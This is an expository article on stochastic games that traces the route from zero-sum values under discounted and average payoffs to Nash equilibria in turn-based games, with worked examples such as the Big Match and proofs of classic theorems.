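# From zero-sum values to Nash equilibria in turn-based and stochastic games: the theorem of Thuijsman and Raghavan and its extensions

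## Stochastic games, values and equilibria

A stochastic game models people or firms who interact repeatedly while their circumstances change. At each stage the game is in one of several states. Each player chooses an action and receives a payoff, and the state and the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The natural solution of such a game is a value, an amount that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. When several players have interests that partly conflict and partly coincide, no single number can serve as the solution. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player such that nobody gains by changing only their own.

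In *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, Thuijsman notes that for several classes of games with long-run average payoffs, the zero-sum case, in which two players have opposed interests, was solved long before anyone knew whether equilibria exist for several players with differing interests. For games in which one player moves at a time, Thuijsman and Raghavan (1997), in *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes*, built an equilibrium from the zero-sum solutions.

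### The model

A finite stochastic game consists of

- players 1, …, n;
- a finite set of states;
- for each player i and each state s, a finite set of actions;
- a payoff rᵢ(s, a) to each player i when the players choose the joint action a in state s;
- a probability p(t | s, a) that the next state is t.

Play can start in any state and never ends. At every stage the players know the current state and everything that has happened so far, and they choose their actions independently. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, interprets the game economically as n firms competing for a market period after period. The market they face next depends, with some randomness, on the present market and on what all the firms do.

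A game is turn-based if, in each state, at most one player has more than one action. Different players may move in different states, and transitions may be random. The older literature, including the title of the 1997 paper, calls this condition "perfect information".

The following turn-based game has two players and two states, and its transitions involve no chance.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
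|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Cross | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Stay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Return | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Neither player wants the game to remain in state 1, where both earn nothing. Player 1 would like the game to stay in state 2 for ever, but player 2 earns more at any stage in which they send it back to state 1.

### Strategies and payoffs

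A strategy specifies, for every finite history of states and actions, the probabilities with which the player chooses among the actions available in the current state. In a stationary strategy, these probabilities depend only on the current state, so the player needs to remember only one rule per state. Vrieze stresses this advantage in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*. A pure strategy never randomises. A strategy can be stationary or pure without being both.

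In the example, a stationary strategy for player 1 is a single number p, the probability of choosing Cross in state 1. For player 2 it is the probability q of choosing Return in state 2. Player 1 could also cross every time until player 2 first returns, then wait forever. This strategy is pure but not stationary. It has finite memory, meaning that a finite automaton reading the history can carry it out. The automaton only needs to store whether player 2 has ever returned.

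A play of the game produces an endless stream of payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃, … for each player, and there are two common ways to turn the stream into one number. The discounted payoff, for a discount factor β between 0 and 1, is the expected value of

(1 − β)(r₁ + βr₂ + β²r₃ + …).

The factor 1 − β puts the result on the scale of a single stage, so a constant stream of 1 is worth 1. The discount factor β can represent the effect of an interest rate or the probability that the game continues after each stage.

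The limiting average payoff is the expected value of the lower limit, as T grows, of the average (r₁ + … + r_T)/T. The definition uses a lower limit because the averages may not converge. If the two players keep the game in state 1 for ten stages, in state 2 for the next hundred, in state 1 for the next thousand and so on, player 1's average keeps rising and falling. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, describes the lower limit as a pessimistic view of the player's income. When all players use stationary strategies, the averages converge, so the upper limit would give the same payoff. With either limit, the payoffs from any finite number of stages have no effect, so a single payoff of 3 for returning does not change player 2's limiting average.

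### Values and equilibria

In a zero-sum game, player 1 maximises a payoff and player 2 minimises it. Each strategy of player 1 guarantees the payoff it yields against player 2's best reply, and the best such guarantee is player 1's maxmin. Each strategy of player 2 likewise caps what player 1 can obtain, and player 2 seeks the lowest cap. The maxmin never exceeds the lowest cap. If the two are equal, the game is determined and the common amount is its value. A strategy that guarantees the value is optimal, and one that guarantees it to within ε is ε-optimal. The value usually depends on the initial state, so a game has one value for each. Shapley proved that discounted values always exist, but whether the same holds for average payoffs remained open until around 1980.

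The central concept for games that are not zero-sum is the ε-equilibrium. This is a profile (one strategy for each player) in which no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.

This condition is simple to check when the opponents play stationary strategies, even though a deviating player may use any history-dependent strategy. Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that the player then faces a Markov decision process, a stochastic game with only one player. Finite processes of this kind have a pure stationary solution under both discounted and average payoffs, so it is enough to compare pure stationary replies.

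Suppose that in the example player 1 always crosses and player 2 always returns. Play alternates between the states, and the averages are 1/2 for player 1 and 3/2 for player 2. If player 1 switched to waiting, their average would fall to 0, and if player 2 switched to staying, theirs would fall to 1. The profile is therefore a stationary equilibrium.

Another equilibrium relies on memory. Let player 2 always stay, and let player 1 cross until player 2 first returns, then wait for ever. Both players average 1. Player 1 cannot do better, because player 1's payoff is never more than 1 at any stage. If player 2 ever returns, player 2 gets 3 once and 0 at every later stage, for an average of 0. If player 1 crossed every time regardless of what player 2 had done, player 2 would return, so the strategies would not form an equilibrium. The equilibrium therefore depends on player 1's threat to wait,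 even though player 1 never carries it out when both players follow their strategies.

### One player against all the others

To connect equilibria with values, we associate n zero-sum games with each n-player game, one for each player. The game for player i, called the one-against-all game, has the same states, actions and transitions as the original game, but uses only player i's payoffs. Player i maximises these payoffs, and all the other players act together as a single opponent who minimises them.

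In the example, player 2 hurts player 1 most by returning every time. Player 1's best reply is to cross every time, so player 1's value is 1/2 from both states. In the game against player 2, player 1 waits for ever whenever the game is in state 1, so player 2's value from state 1 is 0. Player 2's value from state 2 is 1, because player 2 can stay there.

In every ε-equilibrium, each player receives at least their value minus ε. Otherwise, the player could gain more than ε by switching to an optimal or nearly optimal strategy from the one-against-all game. Thuijsman's 1992 monograph records this fact for two players, and the argument is the same for any number. In the example, it rules out every equilibrium in which player 1 averages less than 1/2. However, strategies that give all players at least their values need not form an equilibrium. When player 1 always crosses and player 2 always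 stays, both receive at least their values, but player 2 would gain by returning. Showing that an equilibrium exists takes a further argument.

If the opponents of player i in a turn-based game are merged into one player, the resulting one-against-all game is a two-player turn-based game. In a state where player i has the choice, each opponent has a single action, so the merged opponent does too. In a state where another player j has the choice, player i has a single action and the merged opponent has exactly j's actions.

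The merged opponent also has no more power than the separate players. At each stage at most one of them has a choice to make, and all of them see the same history, so any strategy of the merged opponent splits into one strategy for each member. This can fail with simultaneous moves, because a single opponent can coordinate random choices that separate players would have to make independently. Player i's minmax is the lowest payoff to which opponents who randomise independently can hold player i. In games with three or more players, it can be higher than the value of the one-against-all game.

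### Why discounted games are not the difficulty

Fink proved that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, for any number of players and even when they move simultaneously. The proof combines a fact about best replies with a fixed-point theorem, and it doesn't require zero-sum games.

Start from any stationary profile and consider player i's best response to the others. Player i's best payoffs vᵢ(s) from the various states satisfy

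vᵢ(s) = max E[(1 − β) rᵢ(s, a) + β Σₜ p(t | s, a) vᵢ(t)],

where the maximum runs over player i's mixed actions in s (probability distributions over the available actions) and the others follow the given profile. Suppose someone inserts two different lists of guesses for vᵢ on the right, and the lists differ by at most d. The results then differ by at most βd. Repeating the calculation shrinks any disagreement towards zero, so the equation has exactly one solution.

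The mixed actions that attain the maximum in every state are player i's stationary best replies. The expression on the right is linear in player i's own probabilities, so any mixture of best replies is a best reply, and the set of best replies is convex. Payoffs also vary continuously with the profile, so if a sequence of profiles converges and best replies to them converge too, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit profile. This is the closed-graph property. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires convexity and a closed graph, and it yields a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. Fink wrote the argument in terms of costs that players minimise, and allowed each player a different discount factor.

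Takahashi (1964) proved a companion theorem by a closely related method in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, published in the same volume of the Hiroshima journal. The theorem allows infinitely many actions if they form a compact set and payoffs and transitions vary continuously with them. Instead of using a discount factor, Takahashi assumed that the game stops at every stage with at least some fixed positive probability.

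Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, showed explicitly where the continuity comes from. When the players use stationary strategies, one player's discounted payoffs, on the scale used above, are (1 − β)(I − βP)⁻¹r, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states, r is the list of that player's expected stage payoffs, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever β is below 1, and its entries are ratios of polynomials in the players' probabilities, so small changes in strategy cause only small changes in payoff.

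### How average payoffs jump

The limiting average does not have this property. In the example, when the game starts in state 1, player 2 always stays in state 2, and player 1 crosses with probability p at each stage, player 1's discounted payoff is βp/(1 − β + βp). If p is positive, then with probability 1 player 1 eventually crosses and earns 1 at every stage from then on, so the average payoff is 1.

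| Probability p of crossing | Discounted payoff, β = 0.99 | Limiting average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected wait before crossing is 1/p stages. A longer wait reduces the discounted payoff, which declines smoothly to 0 as p does. A finite wait does not affect the long-run average, so the average payoff is 1 for every positive p and 0 when p = 0. Thuijsman's 1992 monograph contains a two-state game with the same structure.

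Because of this jump, a step in Fink's argument fails. Under average payoffs, every positive p is a best reply to a player 2 who always stays. The probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are all best replies, but their limit, p = 0, is the worst reply. The best-reply correspondence therefore does not have a closed graph, and Kakutani's theorem no longer applies.

A limit of the discounted equilibria that Fink's theorem provides, as β tends to 1, need not be an equilibrium for average payoffs. The discounted payoffs of a fixed stationary profile converge to its average payoffs, but the equilibrium strategies may change with β, and then the limit of the payoffs can differ from the payoff of the limit strategy. For example, if player 1 crosses with probability p = 1 − β, the discounted payoff is β/(1 + β), which tends to 1/2. The strategy tends to never crossing, which has an average payoff of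 0.

The two-state example still has stationary equilibria. Rogers used a three-state zero-sum game of Dean Gillette's, a version of what is now called the Big Match, to show that they need not exist in general. In the only state where choices matter, one player has two actions. The first is the best reply whenever the opponent puts positive probability on a certain action, and the second is the best reply when that probability is zero. No two stationary strategies in this game are best replies to each other.

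Rogers also showed that the fixed-point method works if, whichever pure stationary strategies the players choose, there is only one group of states in which play can end up circulating for ever. Long-run frequencies then vary continuously with the strategies, and a stationary equilibrium for average payoffs exists. The two-state example violates this condition because, if player 1 always waits and player 2 always stays, the game never leaves the state it starts in. Turn-based games can have several such groups of states, so Rogers's theorem does not cover them in general.

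## Zero-sum games with average payoffs, 1953 to 1985

Fixed-point arguments do not produce equilibria for average payoffs in general, so Thuijsman and Raghavan worked from the one-against-all games. They needed to know whether these zero-sum games have values and what kind of strategy achieves them. By 1981 game theorists knew that every finite zero-sum game has a value for average payoffs. In some games only strategies with a long memory come close to the value, but in turn-based games each player has an optimal strategy that is pure and stationary.

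### Shapley's equation

Stochastic games are built from matrix games, which last a single stage. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 simultaneously chooses a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the number in that row and column. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if the players may randomise, every matrix game has a value and both players have optimal mixed actions. We write val[A] for the value of the matrix A.

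Shapley treated a stochastic game as a collection of matrix games, one for each state. Suppose the players already knew the value v(t) of continuing from each state t. In state s they would then face a matrix game in which the entry for actions a and b combines the current payoff with the expected value of the next state. The values must therefore satisfy

v(s) = val[(1 − β) r(s, a, b) + β Σₜ p(t | s, a, b) v(t)] for every state s.

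This is Shapley's equation. It has exactly one solution because of two properties of val that Sorin points out in *Classification and Basic Tools*. Raising the entries of a matrix never lowers its value, and adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the value. So if we substitute two lists of guesses for v into the right-hand side, and the lists differ by at most d, the resulting values differ by at most βd. The rest of the argument is the same as Fink's for best replies.

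The solution is the value of the discounted game. If player 1 uses an optimal mixed action of the matrix game in every state, then from any state s, 1 − β times the current payoff plus β times the value of the next state is at least v(s) in expectation, whatever player 2 does. Applying this n times shows that player 1's expected discounted payoff over n stages, plus βⁿ times the expected value of the state reached, is at least v(s). The last term tends to zero as n grows, so player 1 guarantees v(s). Player 2 can hold player 1 to v(s) in the same way, and both strategies are stationary.

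Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* gives an example with β = 1/2. In state 1 each player has two actions. Player 1 receives 3 if both choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second, and in either case the game stays in state 1. Any other combination pays 0 and moves the game to a state that pays 0 forever. On the scale used here, v(1) is the value of the matrix with rows (3/2 + v(1)/2, 0) and (0, 1/2 + v(1)/2). If we start with v(1) = 0 in the matrix and repeatedly replace it with the resulting value, we get 0.375, 0.488, 0.522 and so on, approaching (√13 − 2)/3, or about 0.535. This limit is irrational, although every number defining the game is rational.

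### The Big Match

In 1957, Gillette introduced long-run average payoffs and a game, now called the Big Match, that remained unsolved for about a decade. Choices matter in only one of the game's states, and the table shows player 1's payoffs there.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, and the game continues | 0, and the game continues |
| Bottom | 0 at this and every later stage | 1 at this and every later stage |

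Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage. As long as player 1 chooses Top, the payoffs average 1/2. If player 1 ever chooses Bottom, the permanent payoff is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Player 1 has a much harder time guaranteeing anything. If player 1 uses a stationary strategy that chooses Bottom with positive probability, player 2 can always choose Left, and the payoff eventually becomes 0 forever. If player 1 never chooses Bottom, player 2 can always choose Right, which also gives 0. Letting the probability of Bottom depend on the stage number doesn't help, because player 2 can choose Left up to a stage after which player 1 is very unlikely to choose Bottom for the first time, and Right from then on.

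The difficulty comes from the unlimited horizon. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* notes that if player 1 knows the length of the game, he can guarantee the value by choosing Bottom with probability 1/(k + 1) when k stages remain. In the discounted game, the optimal probability of Bottom is (1 − β)/(2 − β), and the value is 1/2 for every β. As β tends to 1, this probability tends to 0, and the limit strategy, which never chooses Bottom, guarantees player 1 only a payoff of 0.

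David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the game in 1968 with a strategy that responds to player 2's past choices. Thuijsman gives it in the following form. Suppose that player 2 has so far chosen Left l times and Right r times, and let k = max{0, l − r}. Player 1 then chooses Bottom with probability

ε²(1 − ε)ᵏ.

Player 1 gets a point when Top meets Left, so a large k means that player 1 has been doing well, and under this strategy player 1 then takes less risk of ending the game. If player 2 chooses Right more often, k falls and Bottom becomes more likely, which is bad for player 2.

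To see that the strategy guarantees at least 1/2 − ε, fix any sequence of choices by player 2. This is enough because, as long as the game continues, player 2 has only ever seen Top and so has nothing to react to. Keep a tally as follows:

- when player 2 chooses Right, add the probability that player 1 chooses Bottom at that stage;
- when player 2 chooses Left, subtract 1 − ε times that probability.

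When the lead l − r rises from k to k + 1, for k at least 0, the tally falls by ε²(1 − ε)ᵏ⁺¹. When the lead drops back from k + 1 to k, the tally rises by exactly the same amount. When the lead goes below zero and returns, the tally gains more than it loses. The tally can therefore never fall below

−ε²[(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …] = −ε(1 − ε).

The expected tally at the stage where player 1 first chooses Bottom, or in the limit if that never happens, is the probability of stopping on Right minus (1 − ε) times the probability of stopping on Left. The probability of stopping on Left therefore exceeds that of stopping on Right by at most 2ε. If player 1 never chooses Bottom, then with probability 1 the lead grows without bound, since otherwise the probability of Bottom would keep returning to a fixed positive level. Left then accounts for at least half of the choices in the long run, so player 1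 averages at least 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff overall is at least 1/2 − ε, so the value of the game is 1/2.

No strategy guarantees player 1 exactly 1/2. A strategy that never chooses Bottom guarantees only 0. For any other strategy, some sequence of choices by player 2 leads to a first stage at which player 1 chooses Bottom with positive probability p. Player 2 can follow that sequence, choose Left at that stage and toss a fair coin at every later stage. Player 1 then gets 0 with probability p and 1/2 on average otherwise, so player 1's expected payoff is less than 1/2.

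Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy needs unlimited memory, because the lead can become arbitrarily large. A strategy with finite memory and no access to the stage number guarantees nothing. But *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* gives an ε-optimal strategy that uses the stage number and only two memory states, and switches between them at random.

### The theorem of Mertens and Neyman

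In 1974, Elon Kohlberg extended the solution of the Big Match to every zero-sum game in which play can leave only one state. Two years later, Truman Bewley and Kohlberg proved that the discounted values of any finite zero-sum game converge as β tends to 1. For β near 1, the values and some optimal strategies are power series in a fractional power of 1 − β. Their result left open whether the limit is a value for average payoffs.

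Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman published a proof that it is in 1981. Their theorem, which Mertens and Neyman (1982) also announced in *Stochastic games have a value*, covers every finite zero-sum stochastic game. Let v(s) be the limit of the discounted values from state s. For every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least v(s) − ε from every initial state s, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most v(s) + ε. The same two strategies achieve this

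- in the infinite game, whether the payoff is the lower or the upper limit of the averages;
- in every finite game with more than N stages, where the payoff is the expected average and N depends only on the game and on ε.

The players therefore do not need to know how long the game will last, provided that it is long enough.

Player 1 divides the game into blocks of stages and plays an optimal strategy of some discounted game in each block. Player 1 keeps a score, which rises when the payoffs in a block exceed roughly the value of the current state and falls when they are lower. The score never drops below a fixed floor. A higher score moves the discount factor for the next block closer to 1. In the Big Match, a discount factor closer to 1 means a smaller probability of Bottom, so Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy follows the same pattern, with player 2's excess of Lefts as the score.

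The proof shows that the values of the states at the start of each block converge, and that their limit is on average at least the initial value minus a small error. It also shows that the score is at its floor in only a small fraction of the blocks. Except at the floor, the score tracks the accumulated difference between the payoffs and the values. Since the score cannot fall below the floor, player 1's average payoff cannot be much lower than the values.

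This theorem implies that every one-against-all game has a value, even when the original game has simultaneous moves. However, it guarantees only ε-optimal strategies, which may have to randomise and depend on the whole history.

### The theorem of Liggett and Lippman

In 1969, Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman proved that in every finite turn-based zero-sum game with average payoffs, each player has a pure stationary strategy that is optimal from every initial state. The proof begins with discounted games and lets the discount factor β tend to 1.

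If player 1 chooses in a state, the matrix in Shapley's equation has a single column, and its value is its largest entry. If player 2 chooses, the matrix has a single row, and its value is its smallest entry. In both cases, the player who chooses has an optimal action and doesn't need to randomise. Both players therefore have pure stationary optimal strategies in the discounted game for every β below 1.

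These strategies could in principle change endlessly as β approaches 1. To rule this out, let f and g be pure stationary strategies for players 1 and 2. Player 1's discounted payoffs from the various states form the list

(1 − β)(I − βP)⁻¹r,

where the transition matrix P and the payoff list r depend on f and g but not on β. Each entry is a rational function of β, a ratio of two polynomials. The difference between two rational functions is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. The players have only finitely many pure stationary strategies, so there are finitely many such differences to consider. Some number β* below 1 is therefore larger than every point below 1 at which any of these differences changes sign. For β between β* and 1, the ranking of the payoffs from all pairs (f, g) stays the same in every state.

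Choose one discount factor in this range and let f\* and g\* be pure stationary optimal strategies for it. Write γ_β(s, f, g) for player 1's discounted payoff from state s. Then

γ_β(s, f, g\*) ≤ γ_β(s, f\*, g\*) ≤ γ_β(s, f\*, g)

for all pure stationary f and g and all states s. Because the ranking stays the same, these inequalities hold for every β between β* and 1.

Now let β tend to 1. The strategies in the inequalities are fixed, so each discounted payoff converges to the corresponding average payoff γ(s, f, g). Weak inequalities survive limits, and hence

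γ(s, f, g\*) ≤ γ(s, f\*, g\*) ≤ γ(s, f\*, g).

The jumps in average payoffs described earlier cause no trouble here, because they arise only when the strategies change along with β.

The same bounds hold against opponents who randomise or use the history. If player 2 uses g\*, player 1 faces a Markov decision process, in which some pure stationary strategy is best among all strategies. By the left-hand inequality, no pure stationary strategy earns more than γ(s, f\*, g\*) against g\*, so no other strategy does either. Similarly, if player 1 uses f\*, player 2 cannot push player 1's payoff below γ(s, f\*, g\*). This amount is therefore the value from state s, and f\* and g\* are optimal.

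The optimal strategies are also subgame-optimal, meaning that they remain optimal after every history, which is useful for building equilibria. The strategy f\* has this property, even after player 1 has made mistakes, because it is stationary and so ignores the past, it is optimal from every state, and payoffs from finitely many stages do not affect the average.

The two-state example shows how the threshold β* arises. In the one-against-all game for player 2, where player 1 waits in state 1, player 2 can stay in state 2, which is worth 1, or return, which is worth 3(1 − β). Returning is better only when β is below 2/3, so the pair "wait, stay" is optimal for every β from 2/3 upwards, and therefore also for average payoffs.

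Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, calculated a threshold that works for every turn-based game with n states if all payoffs and probabilities are fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most M in absolute value:

β* = 1 − 1/((n!)² 2²ⁿ⁺³ M²ⁿ²),

where the exponent of M is 2n². For the two-state example, with n = 2 and M = 3, this gives 1 − 1/3,359,232. The formula has to cover the worst case, so it can be far closer to 1 than a particular game requires.

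The proof does not generally extend to simultaneous moves, because players may then need mixed actions, of which there are infinitely many. In the Big Match, player 1's optimal probability of Bottom is different for every β, so no strategy is optimal for all discount factors near 1. Raghavan's example has an irrational value, which is impossible in a turn-based game with rational payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor, because the value of such a game is the payoff from a pair of pure stationary strategies.

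### What was wrong with Gillette's proof

Gillette had already stated the theorem for turn-based games in 1957. As Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014) recount in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, Gillette's proof relied on a variant of a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, and Liggett and Lippman found that the variant was false. Gillette's theorem was correct, but it needed a new proof.

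Hardy and Littlewood proved that if a stream of payoffs is bounded and its discounted payoff converges as β tends to 1, then its averages converge to the same number. Sznajder and Filar (1992), in *Some comments on a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood*, reconstructed a proof in the form game theorists use and collected examples of related cases that the theorem does not cover.

When the averages do not converge, their lower limit can be smaller than that of the discounted payoffs. This happens with the earlier stream that pays 0 for ten stages, 1 for the next hundred, 0 for the next thousand and so on. Its averages repeatedly fall to about 0.09. Its discounted payoffs also rise and fall as β tends to 1, but their lower limit is about 0.28, because discounting spreads the weight more smoothly over the blocks.

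The strategy f\* guarantees player 1 the discounted value for every β near 1. This alone does not show that f\* guarantees the limit of these values as an average, because a history-dependent strategy of player 2 might produce a stream of payoffs whose averages repeatedly fall below its discounted payoffs. The proof above uses the theorem on Markov decision processes to show that player 2 can do no better with such a strategy than with a pure stationary one. According to Gimbert and Kelmendi, Liggett and Lippman combined strategies that are optimal for all discount factors near 1 with a boundedness result by Brown. Gimbert and Kelmendi's own proof does not use discounting. It divides player 1's actions in one state into two groups and shows that player 1 can permanently give up one of the groups without loss.

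### Switching-control games

Some games with simultaneous moves, such as switching-control games, also have stationary optimal strategies for average payoffs. In a switching-control game, both players may influence the payoff in every state, but only one influences the transition, and that player may differ from state to state. Every turn-based game is a switching-control game. The Big Match is not one, because when player 1 plays Bottom, player 2's choice determines whether the permanent payoff is 0 or 1.

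Jerzy Filar proved in 1981 that both players have stationary optimal strategies in every zero-sum switching-control game, though the players may have to randomise. Gurvich and Miltersen note that the probabilities in Filar's strategies are rational whenever the payoffs and transition probabilities are.

An example from Raghavan shows why randomisation is necessary. Player 2 controls the transitions in both states. Left leads to state 1 and Right leads to state 2. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

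| State | Player 1's action | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | Bottom | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | Top | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Bottom | 0 | 5 |

For every β near 1, player 2 plays optimally by choosing Left and Right with equal probability in both states. Player 1's only optimal strategy is to choose Top with probability (7 + β)/8 in state 1 and (5 − β)/8 in state 2. This strategy changes with β, so Liggett and Lippman's argument does not apply directly.

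In this game, however, the limit of player 1's strategies is optimal. Player 1 chooses Top in state 1 and each action with probability 1/2 in state 2. The expected payoff to player 1 is then 3 for Left and 4 for Right in state 1, and 2 for Left and 3 for Right in state 2. Player 1 averages 3 if player 2 keeps the game in either state, and also if player 2 alternates between the states, because the expected payoffs are then 4 and 2 in turn. Player 2's coin tosses hold player 1 to an average of at most 3, so the value is 3. A pure stationary strategy can guarantee player 1 at most 2.

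### Games with additive rewards and transitions

In an ARAT game, whose name stands for "additive rewards and additive transitions", both players may have choices in the same state, but their influences add up:

r(s, a, b) = r₁(s, a) + r₂(s, b),

p(t | s, a, b) = p₁(t | s, a) + p₂(t | s, b).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the contributions of the two players' actions to player 1's payoff. The condition on transitions means that in each state a biased coin, which neither player can influence, decides whose action determines the next state. Turn-based games are ARAT games in which, in each state, one of the players has only one action.

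T. E. S. Raghavan, Stef Tijs and Koos Vrieze studied these games in 1985 and showed that both players have pure stationary optimal strategies. The reason is visible in Shapley's equation. Each matrix entry is the sum of a number that depends only on a,

(1 − β) r₁(s, a) + β Σₜ p₁(t | s, a) v(t),

and a corresponding number that depends only on b. Player 1 should choose the action with the largest number and player 2 the action with the smallest, whatever the other does. Neither has any reason to randomise, so the discounted game has pure stationary optimal strategies. The rest of the proof for turn-based games then applies without change. This is why the construction of equilibria in 1997 could cover ARAT games as well as turn-based ones.

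The following table lists the zero-sum results by class of game.

| Class of game | Payoff | Strategies that achieve or approach the value | Proved by | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All finite games | Discounted | Stationary optimal, possibly mixed | Shapley | 1953 |
| The Big Match | Average | Player 1: history-dependent and only ε-optimal; player 2: stationary optimal | Blackwell and Ferguson | 1968 |
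| Turn-based games | Average | Pure stationary optimal | Liggett and Lippman | 1969 |
| All finite games | Average | ε-optimal, possibly mixed and history-dependent | Mertens and Neyman | 1981 |
| Switching-control games | Average | Stationary optimal, possibly mixed | Filar | 1981 |
| ARAT games | Average | Pure stationary optimal | Raghavan, Tijs and Vrieze | 1985 |

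## Equilibrium by threat of punishment in games without chance, 1975 to 1987

Players can agree on a course of play and threaten to hold anyone who departs from it to the value of their one-against-all game for the rest of play. Ten years before Thuijsman and Raghavan's theorem appeared, Mertens published an argument, found with Neyman, that uses such threats to show that turn-based games without chance moves have pure ε-equilibria under almost any rule for assigning payoffs to plays.

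### The folk theorem

The idea comes from repeated games, which are stochastic games with a single state. Suppose two firms each choose a high or low price at every stage, with the following payoffs to firm 1 and firm 2.

| | Firm 2: high | Firm 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: high | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Firm 1: low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single stage, the low price is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both earn 1. If the game continues for ever and the firms care about average payoffs, both can charge the high price at every stage and earn 2. Each firm threatens to charge the low price for ever once the other has undercut it. A firm that undercuts earns 3 once and at most 1 at every later stage, so its average is at most 1.

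Each firm's minmax is 1, because its rival can hold it to that amount by always charging the low price. According to the folk theorem, the equilibrium payoffs of an infinitely repeated game with average payoffs are exactly those that the players can jointly produce and that give each player at least their minmax. For example, the firms could both charge the high price in two stages out of every three and let firm 1 undercut in the third. They would then average 7/3 and 4/3, and the same threats would sustain the arrangement. The theorem is called a folk theorem because game theorists already knew it in the 1950s, although nobody had published it.

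Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, prove a version of the threat argument for every bounded, prefix-independent payoff that is Borel-measurable, which is a very weak condition. Prefix-independent means that changing finitely many initial moves does not change the payoff. If some play gives each player more than their minmax minus ε, the players can follow that play and punish the first one to leave it, and this is an ε-equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that a player's minmax is the same after every history, because a repeated game has only one state and early moves do not affect the payoff, so the players always face the same game as at the start.

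This is no longer true when the game has several states. A player's prospects can then improve during play, and an agreement that was acceptable at the start may become unacceptable.

### Martin's theorem

Mertens and Neyman considered games in which, after each finite history, one player chooses an action and all players observe it. The games have no chance moves, so the players' pure strategies determine a single infinite play. Each player's payoff can be any bounded function of this play, subject to a mild technical condition. For example, it could be a limiting average, or 1 if the play visits a certain state infinitely often and 0 otherwise.

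David Gale and Frank Stewart introduced the two-player win-lose version in 1953. Player 1 wins if the play belongs to a given winning set, and player 2 wins otherwise. The game is determined if one player has a winning strategy, meaning one that wins whatever the opponent does.

Gale and Stewart proved that the game is determined if player 1's winning set is open, meaning that every win for player 1 is secured after finitely many moves, as when the goal is to reach a certain state. Suppose player 1 has no winning strategy. When player 1 moves, every action leaves player 1 without one, and when player 2 moves, at least one action does, since otherwise player 1 would already have had a winning strategy. By always choosing such an action, player 2 prevents player 1 from ever having a winning strategy. Play then never reaches a history at which player 1 has secured the win, so player 2 wins.

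Many other goals are not settled by any finite history. The Borel sets include the open sets and every set built from them by repeatedly taking complements, countable unions and countable intersections. In 1975, Donald Martin proved that every game with a Borel winning set is determined. Flesch and Solan point out that games with other winning sets are not always determined.

For any number c, the plays in which a player's limiting average exceeds c form a Borel set. The limiting average exceeds c exactly when, for some positive whole numbers k and N, the average over the first T stages is at least c + 1/k for every T ≥ N. For given k and T, whether the average is at least c + 1/k depends only on the first T stages. Requiring this for every T ≥ N gives a countable intersection, and allowing any k and N gives a countable union.

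### From winning sets to values

A payoff function is Borel measurable if, for every number c, the plays with a payoff greater than c form a Borel set. Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2010) note in *Perfect-Information Games with Lower-Semicontinuous Payoffs* that, by Martin's theorem, every two-player zero-sum game without chance has a value if its payoff is bounded and Borel measurable.

The value can be derived from win-lose games in which the maximiser wins if the payoff is more than a threshold c. By Martin's theorem, for each c, either the maximiser can ensure a payoff above c or the minimiser can keep the payoff at or below c. A strategy that wins for the maximiser at one threshold also wins at every lower threshold. There is therefore a number v such that the maximiser can win for every threshold below v and the minimiser can win for every threshold above v.

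For any ε > 0, the maximiser's winning strategy for the threshold v − ε guarantees more than v − ε, and the minimiser's winning strategy for v + ε keeps the payoff at or below v + ε. Hence v is the value, and both players have pure ε-optimal strategies. These bounds hold on every play, so the opponent cannot do better by randomising. The derivation does not determine who wins at the threshold v, and the maximiser may have no strategy that guarantees v.

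The same reasoning applies after any history h. We write vᵢ(h) for the value of player i's one-against-all game once h has occurred.

### The short version of the equilibrium argument

Mertens (1986), in *Repeated games*, a survey that appeared in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians the following year, sketched how to get from these values to an equilibrium. Flesch and colleagues summarise the construction roughly as follows, and Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan (2018), in *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs*, give the same account:

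- each player i starts with an ε/2-optimal strategy in their own one-against-all game;
- if player i deviates, the other players switch to an ε/2-optimal strategy against player i.

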